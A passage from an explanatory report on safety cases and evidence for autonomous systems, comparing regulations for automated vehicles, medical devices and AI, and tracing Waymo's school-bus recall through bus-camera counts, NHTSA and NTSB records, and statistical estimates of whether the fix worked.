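Suppose the hospital had counted ten contacts instead of three after fitting the second beam. By the earlier arithmetic, belief in 85% effectiveness would fall from 70% to less than 0.1%. Before accepting that, the developers should check whether the simulation and the count cover the same conditions. If the beam works but is switched off on half the robots, the hospital would expect about seven contacts, and ten would not be surprising. The simulation could then be right about effectiveness even though the claim that the hospital had implemented the beam was false.

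Staff may also have started to report lighter touches, or the robots may have moved to busier wards. Averaging the simulated 85% with the roughly 17% observed would give 51%, which applies to neither the simulated beam nor the robots in the corridors. If the developers can't find an explanation, they should rely on the less favourable figure when claiming that the robots are safe, and add controls or restrict the robots' use while they investigate.

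Before launch, the judgement has to rest mostly on reviews, feasibility studies and simulations. During a trial in an empty ward, physical tests can replace some of the simulator's assumptions with measurements. Once the robots are in service, counts of actual events should be trusted over predictions for anything that happens often.

For rare harm, this shift may take longer than the robots last. The developers' confidence rose from 70% to 94% after 50 days with three contacts. A whole year without a serious injury would raise the cautious confidence about serious injuries only from 80% to 84%. The hospital will therefore rely for years on simulation and physical tests of the most dangerous encounters. After a major software update, it will also give these methods more weight again for everything else.

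A gradual launch limits the harm if the early evidence is wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and colleagues. A fleet starts with limited use and a prediction that covers only a short period. Safe operation during that period then supports a stronger prediction for the next stage. The hospital might start with five robots on one ward and add more only after each stage meets targets the hospital wrote down in advance.

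### Do safety cases work?

This work is based on the assumption that writing a safety case makes a system safer, or at least helps people recognise an unsafe one. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the empirical evidence for this is weak. All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they have little obvious reason to understate its success.

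The main study Habli and colleagues found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with people who use safety cases. Habli and colleagues consider reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. Critics argue that safety cases cost too much, encourage people to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and take effort away from alternatives such as detailed technical standards. Habli and colleagues find some of these objections credible, but add that most other safety activities haven't been shown to work either, so it is more useful to compare a safety case with whatever else the same money would buy.

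A proposed study of aircraft software would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that an existing aviation software standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the software's hazards better, then count safety events caused by software over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for familiar wheel-braking software but reduces incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the taxiway.

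Such a study would be expensive, and few companies would pay to assure the same system three times. Habli and colleagues think observing real projects is more practicable. Observation could also show how safety cases help, if they do. For example, engineers may understand their system better because they struggled to write the argument. If so, a hospital that uses software to generate its safety case could get a better document but lose most of the benefit.

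## What standards and regulators ask for

The evidence that safety cases work is weak, but regulators in several sectors ask for them. Other regulators ask for only some of the evidence, without an argument connecting it. The table compares nine rules and guidance documents by the evidence a company has to produce and who checks it.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Evidence it asks for | Who produces it | Who checks it |
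|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | Draft, due to take effect in January 2027 | Simulation, track and road tests, feedback from service | Manufacturer | National approval authority, before sale |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles | In force, amended March 2026 | Simulation and other tests, feedback from service | Manufacturer | Approval authority or its technical service, before sale |
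| US crash-reporting order | In effect since June 2025 | Feedback from service (crashes only) | Manufacturer or operator | NHTSA, after a crash |
| UL 4600 for autonomous products | Voluntary standard | Developer's choice, plus feedback from service | Developer | Independent assessor |
| ISO 14971 for medical devices | Third edition | Reviews, feasibility of controls, feedback from service | Manufacturer | Depends on national law |
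| UK Civil Aviation Authority guidance, CAP 1801 | Second edition, June 2021 | Whatever the safety case relies on | Service provider | The authority, for riskier changes |
| UK defence procedure SMP12 | Version 4.6, July 2024 | Reviews, feasibility (through ALARP), tests, feedback from service | Project team and contractors | Independent reviewers and regulators, where necessary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with these duties deferred | Tests before sale, feedback from service | Provider | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system |
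| University of York's SACE guidance | Version 1.1, July 2026 | Reviews and tests before launch | Developer | Whoever reviews the safety case |

Feasibility reviews are the rarest of the four kinds of evidence. British defence projects have to show that every identified risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which is hard to do without explaining why they rejected further controls. EU vehicle rules set a different test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. A robotaxi that is safer than human drivers can pass this test even if its manufacturer rejected a cheap extra sensor.

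The same definition refers to "comparable" services, which suggests using taxis rather than all drivers as the baseline for a robotaxi. Waymo says public data can't fully support a comparison with taxis.

### Naming the goal or naming the evidence

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises what a manufacturer will have to do:

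- submit a safety case to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk
- undergo an audit of its safety management
- show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
- report critical and significant occurrences in service
- fit a device that records safety-relevant data

The rules name these kinds of evidence but set few pass marks. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that the overall goal is for automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human.

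The UN regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties to a 1958 vehicle agreement object, which means at least 13. That seems unlikely, since CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the parties that took part in the June vote were unanimous and that officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

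Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Each country in that agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the rules into national law, and to explain in writing if it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The American vote for the rules therefore doesn't oblige Waymo to submit a safety case to NHTSA.

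The main argument for naming only the goal is that regulators can't foresee every design. Suppose a rule required hospital robots to carry a laser scanner at a fixed height. Inspectors could easily check the height, but a robot could comply even if its beam passed under patients' outstretched legs. A developer who had to meet a goal instead would have to consider whether the scanner detects legs.

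A fixed test is fairer and easier to enforce than a safety case, because inspectors who run the same braking test should get the same result, while reviewers of the same safety case might disagree. Such disagreement matters more with mutual recognition, because a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the most lenient authority and then sell the vehicle in many countries. Draft UN guidance is meant to make authorities more consistent and to explain what evidence they should expect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), drafters were still restructuring the guidance for a meeting in September 2026.

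NHTSA plans a rule on how to assess automated driving. According to the entry published by the Office of Management and Budget, the agency expects to identify driving skills that companies must demonstrate in objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It would first ask for public comments. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

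The EU already combines the two approaches. Its regulation sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires documentation from the manufacturer because the systems are too complex for tests alone. This seems the safest of the three arrangements, because a fixed test can catch a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian in the dark, and the documentation can cover situations that no test covers. It also costs the most, since the manufacturer has to do both.

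UL 4600 and SACE are for the people who write the safety case. UL 4600 sets out the topics a safety case for an autonomous product should cover and leaves the choice of tests to the developer. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, is more procedural. It divides the work into eight stages, from defining the operating conditions, through hazards, requirements and design, to verifying the finished system.

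At each level of the design, SACE lets developers support a safety requirement with direct evidence, pass it down to the next level, or do both. For the robots, they could test whether the whole robot stops before touching a dummy. They could also split the requirement into a detection time for the scanner and a stopping distance for the brakes, and test each part. Testing only the parts would miss a delay between them, like the timing problems on the golf cart's virtual road, so doing both is worth the extra day of testing in the empty ward.

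SACE covers only work done before deployment. It leaves the assurance of individual machine learning components to companion guidance and relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". A hospital that did only what SACE describes would collect no feedback from service and would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

UK defence guidance covers more of the system's life. ASEMS lists nine things a safety case should prove at a minimum, including that the safety requirements are valid and met, that key staff were competent and that the safety management system works as defined. It accepts factual, historical, analytical and test evidence, as well as judgement. The project team should produce a safety case report before user trials, before production and before the equipment enters service, and later reports should give the rate of safety-relevant events.

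### Checking that a control is fitted and that it works

ISO 14971 requires medical device makers to check whether a control is in place and whether it works, and to record both results, which can differ.

Suppose the hospital's second laser beam prevents 85% of contacts on robots where it is active, but technicians forgot to switch it on in ten of the 50 robots. If all the robots are used equally, the fleet's contacts fall by only 68% (0.8 × 85%). A manager who sees only the 68% might order a better beam, when a technician could switch on the ten inactive beams in an afternoon. An inspection record for each robot would show which beams were off.

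The two checks also tend to need different people. A technician can confirm that a beam is on, but someone who understands the hazard has to design the test of whether it detects an outstretched leg.

The standard doesn't specify how to show that a control works, so a manufacturer can use simulation, physical tests or a study with users. It also calls for the manufacturer to keep collecting information after sale and to reopen the risk analysis if necessary. This matters because a control can stop working, for example if staff learn to ignore an alarm.

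People drafting the UN guidance have disagreed over how firmly to say this. One draft described safety assurance as an "evidence-based" process to ensure that safety measures "remain effective". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to delete both phrases and say that the purpose is to monitor the measures' effectiveness. The proposal may only be meant to keep the guidance within what the regulation requires. But if authorities followed the guidance closely, the change would matter, because a manufacturer could satisfy the softer wording by monitoring a failing control for a year without fixing it.

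The English health service divided the work differently in its 2018 clinical safety standards for health software, which gave one set of duties to the manufacturer (DCB0129) and another to the organisation using the software (DCB0160). Each had to keep a hazard log and write a safety case, with a qualified clinician responsible for the process. For the robots, this would make the manufacturer responsible for the scanner and the hospital responsible for wet floors, glass doors and visiting hours. The hospital knows its corridors far better than the manufacturer does, but it might not have anyone who can judge a neural network.

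### Approval before use or enforcement afterwards

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, an authority must approve an automated vehicle's driving system before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a defect. NHTSA is still working on standards for how driverless cars behave, so a robotaxi company has little to certify about how its software drives.

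Approval in advance can stop a dangerous system before it hurts anyone, and the company must put its argument in writing while changes are still cheap. It does not guarantee a careful review, as Boeing's batteries showed. It is also slow. If the authority took three months to approve each software update, every improvement would arrive three months late, including the ones that fix a hazard.

Self-certification lets a company repair its software within days. However, inadequate testing is then discovered only when the public uses the product, and the regulator may act only after several incidents. Self-certification makes most sense where failures are minor and visible, and where the company has more to lose from an accident than from a delay.

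The EU regulation adapts approval to software by providing for an identification number for the parts of the software that matter to the approval, which helps an authority tell which version it approved. Manufacturers can apply only for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, run on a fixed route between hubs, or park themselves in a designated car park. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the cap on the number of self-parking vehicles. Member states still decide how automated vehicles may operate in their traffic.

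In the United States, the FDA authorises many medical devices before sale, so it faces the same problem with updates. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. For example, a manufacturer might get permission to retrain a detector on new images as long as the detector still passes a stated test. This lets the manufacturer release updates faster, while the regulator can still judge the test before anyone knows the result.

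Under the Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2021), a provider has to write a valid safety case for every change to its service, but the authority doesn't necessarily read them all. It considers how dangerous the change could be and how likely the safety case is to contain errors. If the combined risk is low, the provider can go ahead once it has followed its approved procedures. If the risk is above a set level, the provider has to wait for approval.

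Even then, the assessors can't check everything, so they choose a sample according to the risk and what they want to learn. A random sample would give a fair picture of a safety case's overall quality, but if five of its 100 claims were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would have only about a 42% chance of including any of them. An assessor who wants to find the worst errors should start with the claims that would cause the most harm if they were false.

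The guidance also treats each stage of a rollout as a separate system to justify. If the hospital updated its robots ward by ward, the safety case would have to cover the weeks when robots running two software versions shared a corridor. Most of the suggested checks test whether the parts of the argument are present and fit together. A competent assessor has to interpret them, and alone they might not have revealed the error about Nimrod's fire suppression system.

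The EU AI Act uses both outside assessment and self-assessment. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds the providers have set in advance, keep technical documentation and monitor the systems after sale. Providers of many stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, by Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, describes how safety components in machinery are assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The Act leaves cars and aircraft almost entirely to separate legislation.

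The EU has deferred the duties for high-risk systems, so they don't apply yet. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties apply, providers don't have to prepare the evidence they call for unless another law requires it.

### What companies have to report

The American crash-reporting order asks for the least evidence before an accident and some of the most detailed evidence after one. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies have five calendar days to report a crash in which automated driving was in use within the previous 30 seconds, if:

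- somebody died or went to hospital
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a tow truck took away a vehicle (for fully automated systems only)

Companies must report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that, a company has to report a crash only if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if nobody has verified it. Late or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

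The $1,000 threshold excludes many crashes in which another driver bumped a stationary robotaxi. It can also exclude useful reports of a robotaxi braking hard for no reason and being tapped from behind, if the damage is small and nobody is hurt. NHTSA already lacked data on false braking when it wrote its emergency braking rule. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected more broadly that the new version of the reporting requirements dropped some reports and did little about companies that fail to file them.

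In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA replied to similar comments and kept the order unchanged. The agency says thousands of reports since 2021 have shown that minor crashes are less useful for finding defects. That is plausible, since Teoh and colleagues judged most of the robotaxi incidents they reviewed too minor for people to report to the police.

NHTSA also refused to ask for near misses or mileage. It says the order is meant to give early warning of defects and is not currently designed for comparing technologies, and that more data would add to the burden. It expects about 9,574 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours. The burden argument is strong for near misses, because companies would first have to agree on what counts as one. It is weaker for mileage, which outsiders need to calculate crash rates. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of fully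 automated vehicles, so a monthly total from each would be about 800 numbers a year.

NHTSA gives a better reason for not verifying reports before they arrive. It wants them while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and it can investigate further. It could still check a random sample afterwards, much as aviation assessors sample a safety case, without delaying the first reports.

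The order does not require a report when a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because there was no crash. NHTSA can investigate such an event, but it has to learn about it from someone else. The UN rules would require manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, which could include more than crashes, depending on how the final guidance defines them. The EU regulation separates monitoring, in which a manufacturer collects data from its own vehicles and elsewhere, from reporting, in which it passes on data as evidence of safety. An authority that receives only the reported data has to trust the manufacturer's choice of what to report.

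Rules published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, give companies 72 hours to report certain occurrences after they identify a possible danger. The AI Act, as adopted, allows up to 15 days for most serious incidents and ten for a death. The EASA rules cover aviation products in general and don't contain special evidence requirements for machine learning. A short deadline gets a warning to other operators sooner, but the first report will often be wrong about the cause, so the regulator also has to require updates.

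### Who outside the company can see the evidence

NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, which makes the United States unusually open about accidents. However, companies can ask to keep three items confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the written description of what happened. A researcher needs these items to connect a crash to a claim in a safety case. Without them, the reader may know that a robotaxi hit a cyclist at a certain junction but not whether the company has since replaced that software. State officials also rely on the data. In draft comments supporting renewal of the crash-reporting order, AAMVA, which represents the heads of state vehicle agencies, calls the order the main structured source of timely, mandatory incident data.

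European approval gives the authority much more evidence about a vehicle before launch, including the developer's choice of scenarios, test methods and acceptance criteria, but giving evidence to an authority does not make it public. British aviation assessors likewise file an internal report on a change safety case. For defence equipment, ASEMS goes further and says that unclassified safety documents should generally be available to other government departments, regulators and authorised representatives of the public. It also advises keeping safety cases for five years after disposing of the equipment, where no law sets a period. Investigators may need these records after all the project's staff have left.

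Companies can reasonably keep some evidence private. A full safety case can reveal how a product works and where someone could attack it. People may also speak less freely in a HAZOP if they expect the minutes to become public. The aviation rules keep the facts available to the authority but require companies to protect the identity of anyone who reports an occurrence or is mentioned in a report.

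Outsiders find different faults, which is the strongest argument for wider access. Reviewers could raise the CrowdStrike outage only because DeepMind had published its safety case. A regulator with a few specialists is unlikely to think of everything that hundreds of interested readers would. A sensible compromise would be to publish the claims, the test results, the exposure figures and the software version for each incident, and to share design details and witnesses' names only with the regulator.

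The hospital can get this evidence from the robots' manufacturer without waiting for a law. The purchase contract can give it the right to see the raw test recordings, the software history, records of incidents at other hospitals and the operating hours needed to calculate incident rates. The hospital can negotiate this right most easily before it buys the robots, because it will have far less bargaining power once 50 of them are delivering its medicines.

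## Robotaxis and stopped school buses: one control followed through its evidence

The public record of Waymo's recall over stopped school buses is unusually full, because a school district and two federal agencies each gathered their own evidence about the same control.

In the United States, a school bus stopping for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Children may then cross the road in front of the bus. Texas requires drivers in both directions to stop and wait, except those on the far side of a divided highway. The hazard is a robotaxi driving past while a child is crossing. The control is the software that should keep the car stopped until the bus folds its arm back in. Nobody has reported a collision in any of these incidents.

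### An update with a side effect

Waymo's cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused no trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The features could then make a car waiting for a school bus calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Whatever tests Waymo ran before the release either missed this problem or did not prevent the release.

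On 22 September Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept driving. Nobody issued a ticket, and Waymo recognised only later that this was the first known case.

A Waymo car in Atlanta also drove around the front of a stopped bus that day, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October on the basis of one media report about the Atlanta car (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo explained the Atlanta incident differently, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

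In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rising rate of these events and found the fault. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and began to analyze how much risk the fault posed. The company installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls "successful validation".

The recall report gives no further detail about the validation, such as the number of bus encounters Waymo tested, how many were simulated, or what counted as a pass. Only six days separated the committee's decision from the first installation, although the engineers may have started testing earlier in October.

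### What the bus cameras recorded

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras record any car that passes while the stop arm is out, so this evidence doesn't depend on Waymo noticing or reporting these violations.

By 29 October, when the district's lawyers first wrote to Waymo, the cameras had caught its cars 12 times. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had updated its software. On 20 November the district wrote again, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), and reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five of them had happened after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

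The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The five violations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the latest of the 19 happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix. Some or all of the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software. The district still had good reason to feel misled, because Waymo wrote to reassure it on the day the installation began.

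Waymo's explanation also doesn't cover every violation. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 were in Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations would have no public explanation. The district's count starts in the first week of school, so some may have happened before the August release was in wide use. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025.

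The videos raise the same doubt. Reporters who watched them saw some cars stop briefly and then drive around the bus, which matches the fault. Other cars passed the first stop arm and halted beside the bus, or didn't stop at all. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation doesn't match many of the recordings. If Koopman is right, the November fix could have corrected the fault it was written for and still left cars passing buses for other reasons.

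### The request to stop at school times

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo keep its driverless cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This limit on operating conditions would have worked whatever the cause of the violations.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped as requested or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

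Waymo kept driving because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment. A spokesperson told Community Impact that the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers". Waymo also pointed out that its cars had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, and that a car passing a bus could still detect people and brake for them.

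The last argument has some merit, but the law requires everyone to stop partly because a bus can hide a child, and it can hide one from sensors as well as from drivers. The low overall crash rate is less relevant, because a fleet can be much safer than average across millions of miles and still be dangerous in one situation that makes up a tiny share of them.

Koopman proposes a stricter test: in each specific situation, a robotaxi must be no more dangerous than a person who drives carefully and well. By that test, Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operating conditions as soon as the pattern was clear. Koopman lists several ways to do this without a shutdown:

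- avoid scheduled bus stops around the scheduled times, which school districts publish
- avoid bus routes during school runs
- track the buses, for which Austin's district has apparently had an app since 2016
- treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off
- put safety drivers in cars that operate near buses

Under the district's request, Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours. It would probably have lost much less under the milder options, though some buses run late and would fall outside any timetable. If the British ALARP test had applied, Waymo would have had to show that the cost of each option it rejected was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and no such comparison is public.

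Waymo has since accepted limits of this kind in other recalls. NHTSA recorded that the company restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix for cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones, and it tightened its weather limits in response to the risk from flooded roads. Waymo can therefore limit its service quickly. It had no permanent fix yet in those cases, whereas in November 2025 it believed it had one for the school bus problem. That is a fair reason for treating the school buses differently, but it became harder to defend with each new violation.

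### A recall that changed nothing in the cars

The cameras recorded a twentieth violation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The next day Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, including data on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 driving systems, on 10 December.

The recall described the software that every affected car had received by 17 November, though many people took it for a second fix. Koopman counts the recall as a separate failed attempt, which seems to count the same update twice. Violations in December and January are evidence against the November fix, and the recall report gives no sign that Waymo had added another.

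In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, partly to collect data on different patterns of lights. Such data can help a car recognise a bus's signals, so Waymo may have suspected a recognition problem in addition to the fault in the recall, in which cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then moved off. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test.

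Waymo's comparison with human drivers is hard to check. Drivers illegally pass Austin's stopped school buses about 7,000 times a year, and Waymo accounts for a tiny share of that total, but its fleet is also tiny. Koopman divides 24 Waymo violations by about 200 cars in the city to get a rate of 12%, and estimates a rate of about 1% for human drivers.

Robotaxis also drive much more than private cars. By NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles, each Waymo covers around 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four or five times as much as a private car. Adjusting for this reduces the 12% to between 2.4% and 3%, which is still more than twice Koopman's figure for people. But most of those 24 violations happened before the fix was complete, so they can't refute a claim about the updated cars.

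The right measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars handle thousands of these encounters a week across the country. If the number is 3,000 and Austin's share matches its share of the fleet, about 8%, then cars there have 240 encounters a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they would have illegally passed about one bus in 160. Nobody has published the same figure for human drivers.

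The district also observed that 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get a second one. Its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair because it treats 200 cars as one driver, but the cars share their software, so a fix that works should reach all of them at once.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

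The best-documented incident happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules or penalties, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

An empty Waymo was driving towards a school bus on a road with no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before the agent replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and people were driving five of them.

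Here the software had kept the car still, and the human check allowed it to move. The software and the human check are separate controls and need separate evidence. Correcting how the software decides whether the car is blocking a bus would not have prevented this incident, and retraining the agents would not stop a car from driving past a bus without requesting a human check.

Judging the human check would require knowing how often cars query agents about buses, how often agents answer wrongly, and how often agents correct a car's mistake. Even a low error rate could matter. If cars queried agents about 400 buses with active signals each week and agents were wrong 1% of the time, they would wrongly give four cars a week permission to pass.

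Waymo could also make the check less dangerous without making it more accurate. If cars treated every stopped school bus as loading, as Koopman suggests, a mistaken "No" would not release them. Some cars would then wait behind empty buses, which would be annoying but unlikely to hurt anyone. According to School Bus Fleet, Peña told a Senate hearing that remote staff help when a car meets a situation it can't handle. It is unclear, however, why a car that had already stopped for the bus needed permission to keep waiting.

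The NTSB also listed a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* describes another on 19 January, when a car passed a bus while children were waiting to cross. None of these reports has enough detail to determine whether a remote agent was involved.

### How many clean weeks would be enough

At 1.5 violations a week, Austin would expect three in two weeks. If violations happen independently, the chance of seeing none is:

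e^(−1.5 × 2) ≈ 5%

Two weeks without a violation would therefore happen about one time in 20 even if the fix had done nothing. Because of Thanksgiving, the gap between 17 November and 1 December contained at most seven school days without a violation, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time. When Waymo said performance had improved, there was not yet enough camera data from Austin to confirm it. Waymo may have had better evidence from its cars in other cities.

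A tenfold reduction would mean fewer than 0.15 violations a week. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 20 school weeks without a violation (3 ÷ 0.15, by the rule of three), as long as the cars meet about as many stopped buses as before. If one violation occurs in that time, it takes about 32 weeks in total.

The Austin school district's count of violations rose from 19 to 24 by mid-January, in no more than about six school weeks, so Austin did not get 20 weeks without a violation that winter. At the old rate, there would have been about nine violations in six weeks, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The fix may have helped, but these figures could also have occurred if it had no effect.

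Waymo seems to have committed fewer violations over the next seven weeks. In early March, Pickford put the total at 25 tickets. The January counts don't agree exactly, but they suggest no more than three violations in those weeks, when the old rate would have produced about ten. At the old rate, a count that low would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Something had probably improved, which could have been the software, the answers from remote staff or where the cars drove. The NTSB then began investigating another incident in Austin, in which a Waymo passed a school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

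### The recall query

NHTSA uses a recall query to check whether a company's remedy for a recalled defect was good enough. The agency closed its original investigation of Waymo and opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

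NHTSA can open a query into a fix without having found that it failed, and can then close the query without further action or press for a new or wider recall. The query into Tesla's Autopilot remedy was still open a year and a half after it began. NHTSA had published no finding on Waymo by mid-November. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026.

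Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but the period after the fix has also been much longer. If NHTSA counted 100 incidents, 40 of them in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November and 60 in the 35 or so school weeks since, the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7, or by about 61%. If the agency's count ended in January, the same 60 incidents would mean that the rate had risen. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found in the agency's filing that NHTSA had marked the totals as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

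Most of the publicly counted violations in Austin happened before the installation was complete, so NHTSA has probably included many incidents from other places or from Waymo's own records, or left out some of Austin's. Its filing lists only eight citations from the district.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November, excluding the summer holidays. If the claim is accurate and the cars still met as many buses in Austin, that period is just long enough to show a tenfold reduction there, which would be a real achievement. A clean record in Austin is some evidence of improvement because every bus in the district has cameras.

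A lack of citations is much weaker evidence about cities where buses have no cameras, because a car can pass a bus there without anyone issuing a ticket. The event that Waymo itself found on 22 September 2025 led to no citation either. A good record since March would mostly be evidence for whatever Waymo changed during the winter, because the November fix, which NHTSA is reviewing, was already in every car when the December and January violations happened.

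### Where each kind of evidence fell short

| Evidence | What it established | What it missed | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review minutes | Two Waymo committees met, and what they decided | Remote staff as a possible cause, which the recall report does not mention | Who attended, the options they rejected, any dissent |
| Simulation and other tests | Waymo considered the validation successful | Whatever caused the later violations | The encounters tested, the pass mark, whether the tests included remote staff |
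| Feedback from service | The fault, the continuing violations and the agent's wrong answer | Passes that neither bus cameras nor Waymo's monitoring picked up | Encounters with stopped buses, software versions, NHTSA's total |
| Feasibility reviews | Waymo rejected the limit on school hours | Any weighing of milder limits | The cost of each option and the risk it would have removed |

Most of the evidence came from feedback in service, much of it from people outside Waymo. The company's own monitoring detected the first event, and its engineers found a cause within weeks. But the recall report describes only that cause, while the cameras kept recording cars that passed stopped buses for any reason.

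The most interesting gap in the minutes is how the Safety Board used data on how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. The recall report records only that the Board reviewed these rates and then chose a recall. The Board could have used them to judge how serious the problem was, or to conclude that the cars were safe enough to keep driving at school times.

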